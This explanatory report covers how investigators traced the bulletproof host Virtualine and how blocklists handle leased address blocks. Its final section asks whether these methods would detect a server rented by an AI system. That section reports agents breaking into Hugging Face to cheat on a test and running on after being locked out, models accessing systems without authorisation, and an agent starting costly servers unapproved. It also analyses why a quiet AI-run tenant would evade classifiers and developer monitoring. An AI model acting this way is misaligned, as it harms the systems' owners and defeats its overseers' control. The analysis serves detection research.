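The proposers also gave an example of how little a customer's record needs to contain. A provider called SuperLIR assigns addresses to a company called CarFactory, but the record doesn't mention CarFactory. It gives the letters of the alphabet as the network's name and lists SuperLIR's own staff as the contacts. RIPE NCC confirmed that this complied with the policy even before the change. Denis Walker disagreed, pointing to a sentence in the old policy that required the customer's contact details. The new policy omits that sentence. A provider that has recorded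 its customers this way can now combine their entries, and an investigator would have to ask the provider how many customers they cover.

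## How investigators traced Virtualine and related networks

A vague or forged address record can defeat an automatic detector, but it matters less to an investigator who already suspects a particular operator. The investigator can compare the record with forum posts, logos, payments and other public traces. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host that rented servers to criminals, is a recent example. On 27 October, the US Department of Justice (2026), in *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, announced the seizure of virtualine.net and listed five other names for the business: Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. Dutch police seized servers in the same operation.

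Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats, had already linked four of those five names to Virtualine. Its November 2025 report, *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, named Secury, Spamhouse and Lanedo. The company added Omegatech in 2026, months before the seizure.

### Advertisements, logos and borrowed names

Investigators could easily establish that Virtualine tolerated abuse because it advertised the fact. In September 2024, according to the Department of Justice, it told a user of the forum Exploit.in that it allowed phishing, spam, port scanning and card fraud on its servers, but not terrorism or child abuse material. In June 2025 it boasted on another forum about how much abuse it had ignored. By March 2026 it was offering an "additional protection plan" for customers whose servers had drawn an official police request. Under the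 plan, Virtualine would move the server to a shell company it described as unaffiliated, then switch it back on.

Posts like these don't show which addresses the operator controls, so Recorded Future looked for details shared by supposedly separate businesses. A forum user called Secury, whose profile picture was Virtualine's logo, promoted a service named Proxio. The same logo appeared on the website of Anti-Red, a self-described bulletproof host whose site was also connected with the name Spamhouse. The Proxio and Anti-Red websites shared an IP address whose hosting history also included virtualine.net, virtualine.org and lanedo.net.

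Two more domains on the address led to networks with stolen identities. The first, metaspinner.net, had lapsed in the mid-2000s. Somebody re-registered it in April 2025, and a week later a new network, AS209800, appeared under the name of metaspinner net GmbH, a real software company in Hamburg. The real company later gave Recorded Future a forged registration agreement, which a quick check of the public company register would have exposed. The second domain, vonie.net, had once been connected to a network in the name of VSVK Onderhoud, a Dutch construction firm with no telecommunications business.

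Some of these clues are weak on their own. Anyone can copy a logo, and although Virtualine and metaspinner.net both gave a virtual office in London's Covent Garden as their address, so did several other hosts, including Aeza and Stark Industries. They may all have just bought the same mail service. The shared web server is better evidence, unless it was ordinary shared hosting with hundreds of unrelated sites. Eight of the domains on it belonged to Virtualine or other suspicious hosting and proxy businesses, and some of those also shared the logo or the office address. So much overlap would be an odd coincidence.

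### Address blocks that moved together

The best evidence that one operator stood behind several networks came from address blocks that changed names and routes at the same time. These are the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | AS209800 appears under metaspinner's name |
| 3 October 2025 | AS209800 announces twelve blocks, in three ranges totalling 3,072 addresses |
| 13 October 2025 | An organisation called Lanedo GmbH appears in RIPE's database |
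| 16 October 2025 | Lanedo Datacenter appears there too and receives all twelve blocks, which Railnet now announces |
| 21 January 2026 | Address blocks begin moving from Railnet to Omegatech |
| 11 February 2026 | Silent Push, another threat intelligence company, notices the move |
| 27 October 2026 | The Department of Justice announces the seizure |

The twelve blocks came from a Turkish address provider, MGN Teknoloji. The botnet control servers on them apparently stayed where they were through the change on 16 October. Recorded Future had counted at least 76 control servers on metaspinner's network around the time of the move, and by 27 October it counted more than 80 on Railnet, which it attributed to the new blocks. WHOIS alone would look much the same if a provider had innocently taken addresses back from an abusive customer and rented them to a new one on the same day. Lanedo was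 also the name of a real software consultancy in Hamburg, so the new holder had borrowed an identity, as the old one had. The new holder's website sat on the same server as Virtualine's.

It is less clear whether Railnet belonged to Virtualine's operator or was a supplier with one very large customer. Routing data would look the same in both cases. Railnet was set up in Kentucky in April 2024 and announced 19 blocks in August 2025. Virtualine leased at least 14 blocks that Railnet announced. If those were among the 19, Virtualine accounted for about three-quarters of the network. Railnet also announced blocks for two other brands, DripHosting and RetryHost. The Department of Justice's list of aliases doesn't include Railnet.

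Recorded Future and Silent Push separately spotted the next move. *virtualine clickfix attribution*, by the pseudonymous blogger 0xdevbot, quoted Recorded Future before the seizure as giving 21 January 2026 as the date of the first shift from Railnet and saying with high confidence that Virtualine operated Omegatech. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* reports that Silent Push spotted the same move three weeks later and found Virtualine Technologies inside the new network. Even the later date is more than eight months before the seizure. As with Bitcanal in 2018, identifying the network took much less time than acting against it.

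Aeza Group, a Russian host, changed names faster after the United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. A Serbian company called Smart Digital Ideas was formed within hours, and Recorded Future saw Aeza begin moving its American addresses there within a day. On 3 July the Serbian company received a /24 that Aeza had used, and on 4 July the block passed to Hypercore, a British company. Three days later Smart Digital Ideas got an AS number, and its RIPE record listed Aeza International as the sponsor, which made the link between the two companies unusually easy to trace. Silent Push also detected the move and cited it as an example of what its paid data feed could do.

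### Payments

Payments can link two brands that have nothing else in common, because customers of both may pay into the same wallet. Virtualine took bitcoin directly, under a label promising no anti-money-laundering checks. The transactions were public, but someone still had to work out who owned the wallets.

Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports on an analysis that TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, published after the seizure. TRM found that a Russian drug marketplace accounted for almost 44 percent of the direct payments that Virtualine received in 2026, a sextortion scheme (blackmail with intimate images) for nearly 17 percent and a cryptocurrency mixer for almost 13 percent. Ransomware groups accounted for about 5 percent, other cybercrime services for 3 percent and malware for 2 percent. Virtualine received almost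 a fifth of the illicit money that TRM could trace to bulletproof hosts that year, though other hosts took in more money overall.

These shares measure money, so they are a poor guide to how many customers engaged in each activity. One marketplace that paid a lot could outweigh hundreds of small phishing customers. The shares also depend on whose wallets TRM can identify. A mixer pools many people's coins to hide where they came from, so a payment from one might cover the mixer's own hosting or that of any customer who sent coins through it before paying. The payments also don't show which server a customer rented. They help establish that Virtualine served criminals, but a company that wanted to block those criminals' servers would still need the routing evidence.

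### What the seizure confirmed and what Virtualine disputes

The alias list is the closest thing to a test of Recorded Future's attributions. It includes four of the names that the company had linked to Virtualine. It omits others, including Proxio, Anti-Red and metaspinner, but their absence neither confirms nor refutes those links. The matches would be more convincing if the two lists were independent, but private researchers helped with the investigation, and the investigators could have read the published reports.

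A court authorised the seizure of the domain, which in the United States requires only probable cause, not a conviction. The Department of Justice hadn't named any operators or announced charges when Martin (2026) wrote about the case in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*.

The Dutch seizure may eventually reveal more. Police took dozens of servers and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster*. That article doesn't name the company, but Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* identifies it as Virtualine and adds that hundreds of virtual servers went down. Because there were several times as many customers as virtual servers, the records probably include former customers or customers whose servers were elsewhere.

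Police describe all 3,000 customers as having used the servers for crime. That seems too sweeping so soon after the raid, given that a third of MaxiDed's customers never bought a server on which abuse was allowed. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* adds that such hosts rarely ask for personal details, which may limit what the data can prove about anyone. But if the records include server addresses, researchers could compare them with the blocks that Recorded Future and Silent Push had attributed to Virtualine, which would be a far better test than a list of names.

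Virtualine disputes the most serious allegation against it, the Department of Justice's claim that it knowingly hosted a forum where users sold sexual images of minors. Virtualine had assigned the forum an address about a month before complaints started arriving in January 2026 from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer. The department says Virtualine kept the forum online and helped it build a second site.

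Virtualine responded within hours of the seizure with an open letter on another domain. CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reports that Virtualine categorically denied helping to distribute child abuse material and called the sexual exploitation of children a crime against humanity. It said only that the other allegations deserve a fair investigation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Virtualine, l'FBI sequestra il dominio del bulletproof hosting*. Virtualine's forum posts banned child abuse material, which is consistent with its denial. But the repeated complaints would be much stronger evidence of what it knew, if the prosecutors' account of them is right.

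The letter's author also wrote that Virtualine could rebrand and carry on, perhaps in a day or less. Silent Push found parts of Omegatech's network still reachable after the seizure, though few other networks were still carrying its routes.

### The provider they had in common

Most of the networks in Recorded Future's report bought connectivity from aurologic, a German company near Frankfurt that also rents out servers and data-centre space. In August 2025 aurologic carried about 95 percent of Railnet's blocks. It was the only upstream provider for the metaspinner network, for all eleven blocks of Global-Data System, and for both /24s of Femo IT Solutions, a British company that Recorded Future believes belongs to the bulletproof host Defhost. It also carried about half of Aeza International's blocks. An appendix lists 22 active networks linked to aurologic.

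So many abusive networks use aurologic as an upstream provider that Recorded Future suspects aurologic of either failing to vet its customers or accepting what they do. Recorded Future doesn't claim that networks with the same upstream provider must have the same operator, and Mahjoub's university networks illustrated in 2014 that they need not.

Joseph Hofmann, who runs aurologic, had answered much of this before the report came out. In April 2025 he denied that the company had any considerable history of bulletproof hosting and said its staff followed the law when they received abuse reports. He had told journalists in 2024 that he would act when authorities contacted him formally, and that if he dropped every suspect customer he would eventually have no sales. Under its terms, the company passes complaints to the customer and may cut off an address if the problem remains after 24 hours.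 Recorded Future concedes that this may be entirely legal in Germany, where a carrier has no general duty to monitor its customers.

Part of the defence is reasonable. A Dutch government paper published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, acknowledges that hosting companies often don't know which customers misuse their services, and that those customers can resell them. A carrier is even further removed from the end user. But ignorance is hard to claim in the case of Aeza. Hofmann said in July 2025 that the sanctioned Aeza Group LLC wasn't his customer, and routing data support this. Its British affiliate, Aeza International, was a customer, and remained one after Britain sanctioned it by name that September.

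Recorded Future's numbers don't show whether aurologic is unusual for a carrier of its type. The report doesn't count aurologic's honest customers or compare it with similar carriers, and any company that sells cheap connectivity to small hosts will attract some bad ones. The report's figures for DDoSia, a pro-Russian attack tool, are also hard to reconcile. Recorded Future says aurologic and the networks it supplied had about 13.5 percent of DDoSia's control servers, but four networks in the appendix, including Aeza International, add up to 22.5 percent in the report's breakdown. Some of the four may have used aurologic for only part of the year, but Recorded Future doesn't explain the gap.

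If aurologic dropped these customers, it could seriously disrupt Global-Data System, which has only one upstream provider. But a dropped customer can move to another provider, as Aeza did when it came to aurologic in 2024 because DataCamp had ended its contract.

### From a finding to a blocklist

Spamhaus publishes two lists, based on judgments about operators, that firewalls can use. DROP, which absorbed EDROP, lists address ranges, while ASN-DROP lists whole networks by AS number. Neither depends on a routing-based score like ASwatch's. Whether a list identifies an operator by address range or AS number matters a great deal when the operator leases its addresses and changes networks.

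Suppose a defender had decided on 3 October 2025 to block the metaspinner network. Thirteen days later, its addresses moved to Railnet:

| What the defender blocks | Still works after the move? | Who might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Only addresses with known control servers | Yes, until the operator uses others in the range | Almost nobody |
| All three ranges | Yes | The next company to lease them |
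| AS209800 | No | Almost nobody |
| Everything that aurologic carries | Yes | aurologic's honest customers |

Blocking the AS number would have been nearly useless within two weeks. According to Help Net Security, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, Britain's NCSC and other agencies warned in a joint advisory in November 2025 that a bulletproof host can get a new AS number in two to five business days and move the same address ranges to it. Silent Push counted 50 such hosts that lost their AS numbers in the year before the seizure. If the advisory is right about the timing, many of them could have been back within days.

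That favours blocking ranges, but a wrong or outdated range block does more harm. The 76 known control servers used at most 2.5 percent of the 3,072 addresses. A defender who blocks the rest relies entirely on the judgment that one abusive operator controls them all. If that is right, the block also stops servers that nobody has reported yet. But customers of an honest reseller using some of the space may have their mail bounce and their websites fail to load, and few will know why.

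Old blocklist entries are also a problem, because leased addresses pass to new users. But removing an entry automatically when its block gets a new holder and a new route can unblock addresses that are still being abused. On 16 October 2025, the twelve blocks got a new holder, a new name in WHOIS and a new announcing network. Automatic removal would have unblocked all twelve while at least 76 control servers were running. A rule strict enough to catch the new holder, Lanedo Datacenter, would also keep blocking honest companies that lease addresses with a bad history, so somebody has to examine each new holder. A reviewer would quickly have found that Lanedo had existed for less than a day.

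How much certainty a defender needs depends on who does the blocking. Let *H* be the harm from blocking an honest range and *A* the harm from leaving an abusive one reachable. If *p* is the probability that the range is abusive, blocking it makes sense when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *A*)

The same list entry can justify a block by one network but not by another. A small company whose staff never visit websites in the range might set *H* at a tenth of *A*, and could then block at any probability above 9 percent. An internet provider with millions of subscribers might set *H* at 20 times *A*, because its block could cut off an honest host from much of a country, and it would then need a probability above 95 percent.

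### How far to trust this kind of tracing

The investigators don't supply the probability that the formula needs. Recorded Future has high confidence that Defhost controls Femo and medium confidence that Global-Data System is linked to PrivateAlps, a host that advertises that it doesn't check customers' identities. Recorded Future doesn't say how often its high-confidence judgments turn out to be right. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for this kind of work.

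The Virtualine case is encouraging, but it includes only four confirmed names. Even if those were a random sample of Recorded Future's attributions, finding no errors among four would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate of zero to about 60 percent. The sample wasn't random, because the names come from a case that ended in a seizure, and the FBI and Dutch police presumably chose a target with good evidence. Analysts also seldom publish the result when a shared office address leads them to the wrong company.

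A white paper by Silent Push has entries on both Railnet and Femo, two of the networks in Recorded Future's report. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one company may have started from the other's work, though they may also have reached the same conclusion separately. Both companies sell threat data, which gives them a reason to publicise dramatic early detections, so the public mostly sees their successes. That doesn't make the findings false, and a vendor that often blocked honest hosts would lose customers.

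Correctly attributing a network is also different from attributing an attack. 0xdevbot reached Omegatech by looking up IP addresses from a malware campaign, and Omegatech's link to Virtualine showed who was behind the hosting. That link couldn't show which customer ran the campaign, because a host with thousands of customers will turn up in many unrelated attacks.

Nobody can estimate recall from these investigations, but their starting point suggests what they miss. Recorded Future singled out networks with many malicious servers for their size. Femo, which has 512 addresses, and metaspinner both stood out by that measure. A merchant who rents single servers from 276 companies, like one of MaxiDed's, would barely raise the share of malicious servers at any of them. Virtualine was traceable because it leased whole address blocks, moved them together and advertised under a logo.

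Successful seizures may push more of the trade towards hosts that are harder to trace. Martin reports Intel 471's August 2026 finding that disruptions had driven customers to newer hosts run by former resellers. Intel 471 describes the resulting market as more fragmented, with upstarts in place of a few dominant hosts. Investigators would then have more operators to follow, each with fewer addresses and a shorter history.

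## Whether these methods would flag a server rented by an AI system

Network scores, address clusters, the 2017 classifier and investigators' tracing are all used to find hosts that tolerate abuse. None of them tests whether a customer is a person, a company or an AI system. If an AI system rented and ran a server without its developer's authorisation, these methods could flag the server only if its reseller or neighbours looked bad enough for the whole address block to be flagged, or if the server's own activity resembled known abuse.

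### Evidence that AI systems can obtain servers

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, with no person involved in its operation. It would rent new machines through cloud providers' interfaces and treat each one as disposable, much as MaxiDed's customers did. The paper is conceptual, so it isn't evidence that such a system exists.

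*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured some of the necessary skills separately. In 2025 the institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, such as signing up for an Amazon cloud account with simulated email and text-message checks. The models were good at navigating providers' websites, choosing a server of the right size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photo of a fake ID, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running.

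The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts would reach 50 percent this way. That success rate may be enough for a sign-up form, since a system that fails can try again. UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every part could do the whole job. It expected newer image generators to help models a lot with the identity check, so the 2025 failures are weak evidence of what current systems can't do.

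METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a later assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents at these companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which they would operate without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. This conclusion concerns agents already working inside an AI company, and doesn't show that they could or would rent a server elsewhere.

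In May 2026, an AI agent started five large servers at Amazon, each with 48 virtual processors, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). Its operator had set it to scan DN42, a network that volunteers run as a hobby. The agent started the servers with no spending limit or human approval, and within 24 hours the operator owed $6,531.30, which Amazon later cut to $1,894.

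The agent was working for a person who paid the bill, so this wasn't strictly an AI-run tenant. The evidence is also thin. Kelly points out on a software vendor's blog that the story rests on one network operator's write-up and on statements by the agent's operator, which outsiders can't check.

### Where the agents ran in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to cheat, because the company might have held the test's solutions. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according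 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that the agents used a customer's sandbox (an isolated test environment) on another platform as a staging post, but earned no money and did not rent or buy any computing power. Someone else was paying for every machine they used. In hosting terms, the platform with the sandbox was an abused host. A method that counts attacks by address would have attributed the attacks to that platform or its customer, and searching for bulletproof resellers would have been the wrong approach.

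Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models accessed real systems without authorisation. All three traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments with a live internet connection, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. None of these accounts mentions a bulletproof host or describes an AI system that paid for its own server. Such cases could still have gone unnoticed or unreported.

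Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from new technologies, thinks renting is a plausible next step. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he describes a hypothetical AI system that contacts a computing provider and moves to hardware its developer doesn't control. ITWeb argues that purchasing decisions are now the only remaining obstacle, because agents have already earned money online and payment systems for them exist. That conclusion seems premature because, as with the RepliBench tasks, an agent that succeeds at each part may still fail at the whole.

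Other experts dispute that the July agents were "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training rewarded, in sandboxes with very lax security. This dispute hardly matters for detection, because an agent that rents a server to finish an assigned task, without its developer's permission, leaves the same records as one pursuing its own goals.

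### Two tenants compared

Imagine two AI-run tenants, each renting from a small reseller at a large hosting company. WHOIS contains a separate /29 for each of them.

- **The phishing tenant** runs 30 phishing sites, each with its own hostname, on four of its eight addresses.
- **The quiet tenant** runs a model on one address and makes outgoing connections to websites and other online services. It has one or two domain names at most, and nobody complains about it.

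The phishing tenant gives the same signals as a human criminal. Its hostnames appear in passive DNS and its addresses may end up on blocklists, but neither source shows whether a person or an AI system set up the sites. Its block also passes the 2017 classifier's filter, which requires more than 10 hostnames and more than a quarter of the addresses in use. The classifier flagged a third of the blocks where Alrwais and colleagues bought hosting from bulletproof sellers, which is probably the best guide to its chance of flagging this block. MANTIS would probably flag the sites within days, while the classifier might take months.

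The quiet tenant's single address makes up 12.5 percent of its /29, and it has too few hostnames, so it fails both conditions and the classifier never scores it. This happens because the classifier relies on passive DNS, and a server that only makes outgoing connections doesn't need a domain name.

The filter would also drop a human customer who rented a server for backups. It would drop the phishing tenant if all 30 sites were on one address, because that tenant would also be using only an eighth of its block.

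The table compares the main methods. Entries marked "inference" are judgments about how a method would perform. The other entries follow from the method's rules and the description of the tenants.

| Method | Phishing tenant | Quiet tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse counts for whole networks (FIRE, BGP Ranking) | Adds at most four addresses to a large company's total, probably too few to matter (inference) | Adds nothing |
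| Routing behaviour (ASwatch) | Doesn't change the provider's routes | Doesn't change the provider's routes |
| Blocklisted addresses per block | Stands out if all four addresses are listed (inference) | Nothing to count |
| Matching server software | Might match known bad servers nearby (inference) | A match would probably be a coincidence (inference) |
| Domains judged by their neighbours (MANTIS) | Probably flags the sites, but doesn't identify the tenant (inference) | Little or nothing to classify |
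| The 2017 classifier | Scores the block, with perhaps a one in three chance of flagging it (inference) | Drops the block before scoring |
| Leases inferred from routing | Block too small to examine | Block too small to examine |
| Investigators' tracing | Could start from the phishing sites or from the reseller (inference) | Would have to start from the reseller (inference) |

The quiet tenant's column describes a tenant whose connections are harmless. If the tenant scanned other networks or tried to break into them, the targets could report its address, which could end up on a blocklist like that of any other attacking server.

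Targets may not report everything, though. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September that its models might have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their sites. Some of them may have known already, but if OpenAI had to review its own records to find out whom to notify, targets had probably not reported every case.

### When the neighbours get the block flagged

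Many resellers' customers have no WHOIS record of their own. If the quiet tenant had none, it would share a recorded block with other customers, whose hostnames could make the block pass the filter. Those customers might not belong to the same reseller, since Alrwais and colleagues found that providers such as ColoCrossing occasionally put several resellers in one sub-allocation.

In that case the tenant's chance of being in a flagged block is roughly

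P(flagged) = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*

where *q* is the probability that the block belongs to a bulletproof reseller, *r* is the classifier's recall on such blocks and *f* is its false positive rate on others. Taking one third for *r* and the cross-validation figure of 1.6 percent for *f*, the chance is 1.6 percent if the reseller is certainly honest and 33 percent if it is certainly bulletproof. If there is a one in ten probability that the reseller is bulletproof, the chance is 4.8 percent. The quiet tenant's own behaviour doesn't enter into the calculation.

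Such a flag wouldn't help anyone find AI-run tenants. Suppose that 20 of the 192,000 blocks in an average scan each contained one AI-run tenant. The classifier flags about a tenth of all blocks, so if these tenants were distributed like other customers, about two of them would be in flagged blocks. An investigator would have to examine about 10,000 flagged blocks to find each one, which is no better than choosing blocks at random. Even if AI-run tenants were five times as likely as other customers to be in flagged blocks, the investigator would still have to examine about 2,000 to find each one.

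It's hard to say whether AI systems would favour bulletproof hosts. A system that can't pass an identity check is limited to hosts that don't require one, and bulletproof hosts rarely ask for personal details. But a system whose server attracts no complaints gains little by paying extra for a host that ignores them.

Blocking can affect an AI-run tenant that nobody has identified. If Spamhaus lists a reseller's whole range on DROP, any network that uses the list will refuse connections from every tenant in that range, including a quiet one run by an AI system. This would limit what the tenant could reach, but the network operators wouldn't know they had blocked an AI system.

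### Who might see more

Hosting companies can check a customer's identity at sign-up, which outside researchers can't do. In 2016 the two providers that Alrwais and colleagues tested checked only a phone number. RepliBench suggests that a selfie and ID check would have stopped 2025 models, but there's less reason to rely on that now. Identity checks also don't establish who is using an account after it is opened. The person behind the DN42 agent was a paying customer, and Aguirre points out that an AI system could run on servers without the paying customers knowing.

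Billing exposed the DN42 agent. In a comment quoted by Kelly, the operator said they had stopped it because of the cost charged to their card. By then it had been running for about a day. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn cloud billing lags about a day behind what agents spend. The article also describes a three-person agency that got a $14,000 bill for one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon.

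In both cases, a person had to pay an alarming bill, which gave them a reason to investigate. If an AI-run tenant paid with its own money, no person would be billed, and a hosting company has little reason to question a customer who pays on time. The DN42 agent was also unusually wasteful. Cross estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, and a bill that small would not have alarmed anyone.

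A provider's traffic records might show that a server hosts no websites but contacts many outside services, and data on processor use, if the provider collects it, might show that the server is busy all day. The same is true of servers running a search engine's crawler or a student's experiments with a free model, so a detector based on this pattern would probably flag far more ordinary customers than AI-run tenants. How many providers look for such patterns, and what they find, is unknown.

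Reselling divides this information between companies. The upstream provider can see the traffic, but its records list the reseller as the customer. The reseller knows which account pays for the server, but may not monitor what the server does. Alrwais and colleagues report that many cheaper providers largely left abuse complaints to their resellers. If the reseller is bulletproof, a complaint about a server rented by an AI system then goes to the company least likely to act on it.

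Hugging Face, the target, and OpenAI, the developer, saw the most of the July attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting them down, according to ITWeb. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, Axios reports.

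Monitoring can therefore work, if slowly, while the agents run on the developer's own computers. It could also help if a rented server sent requests to a model the developer still hosted, because the developer could examine them. But the quiet tenant runs the model on the rented server, so the developer would have nothing to monitor.
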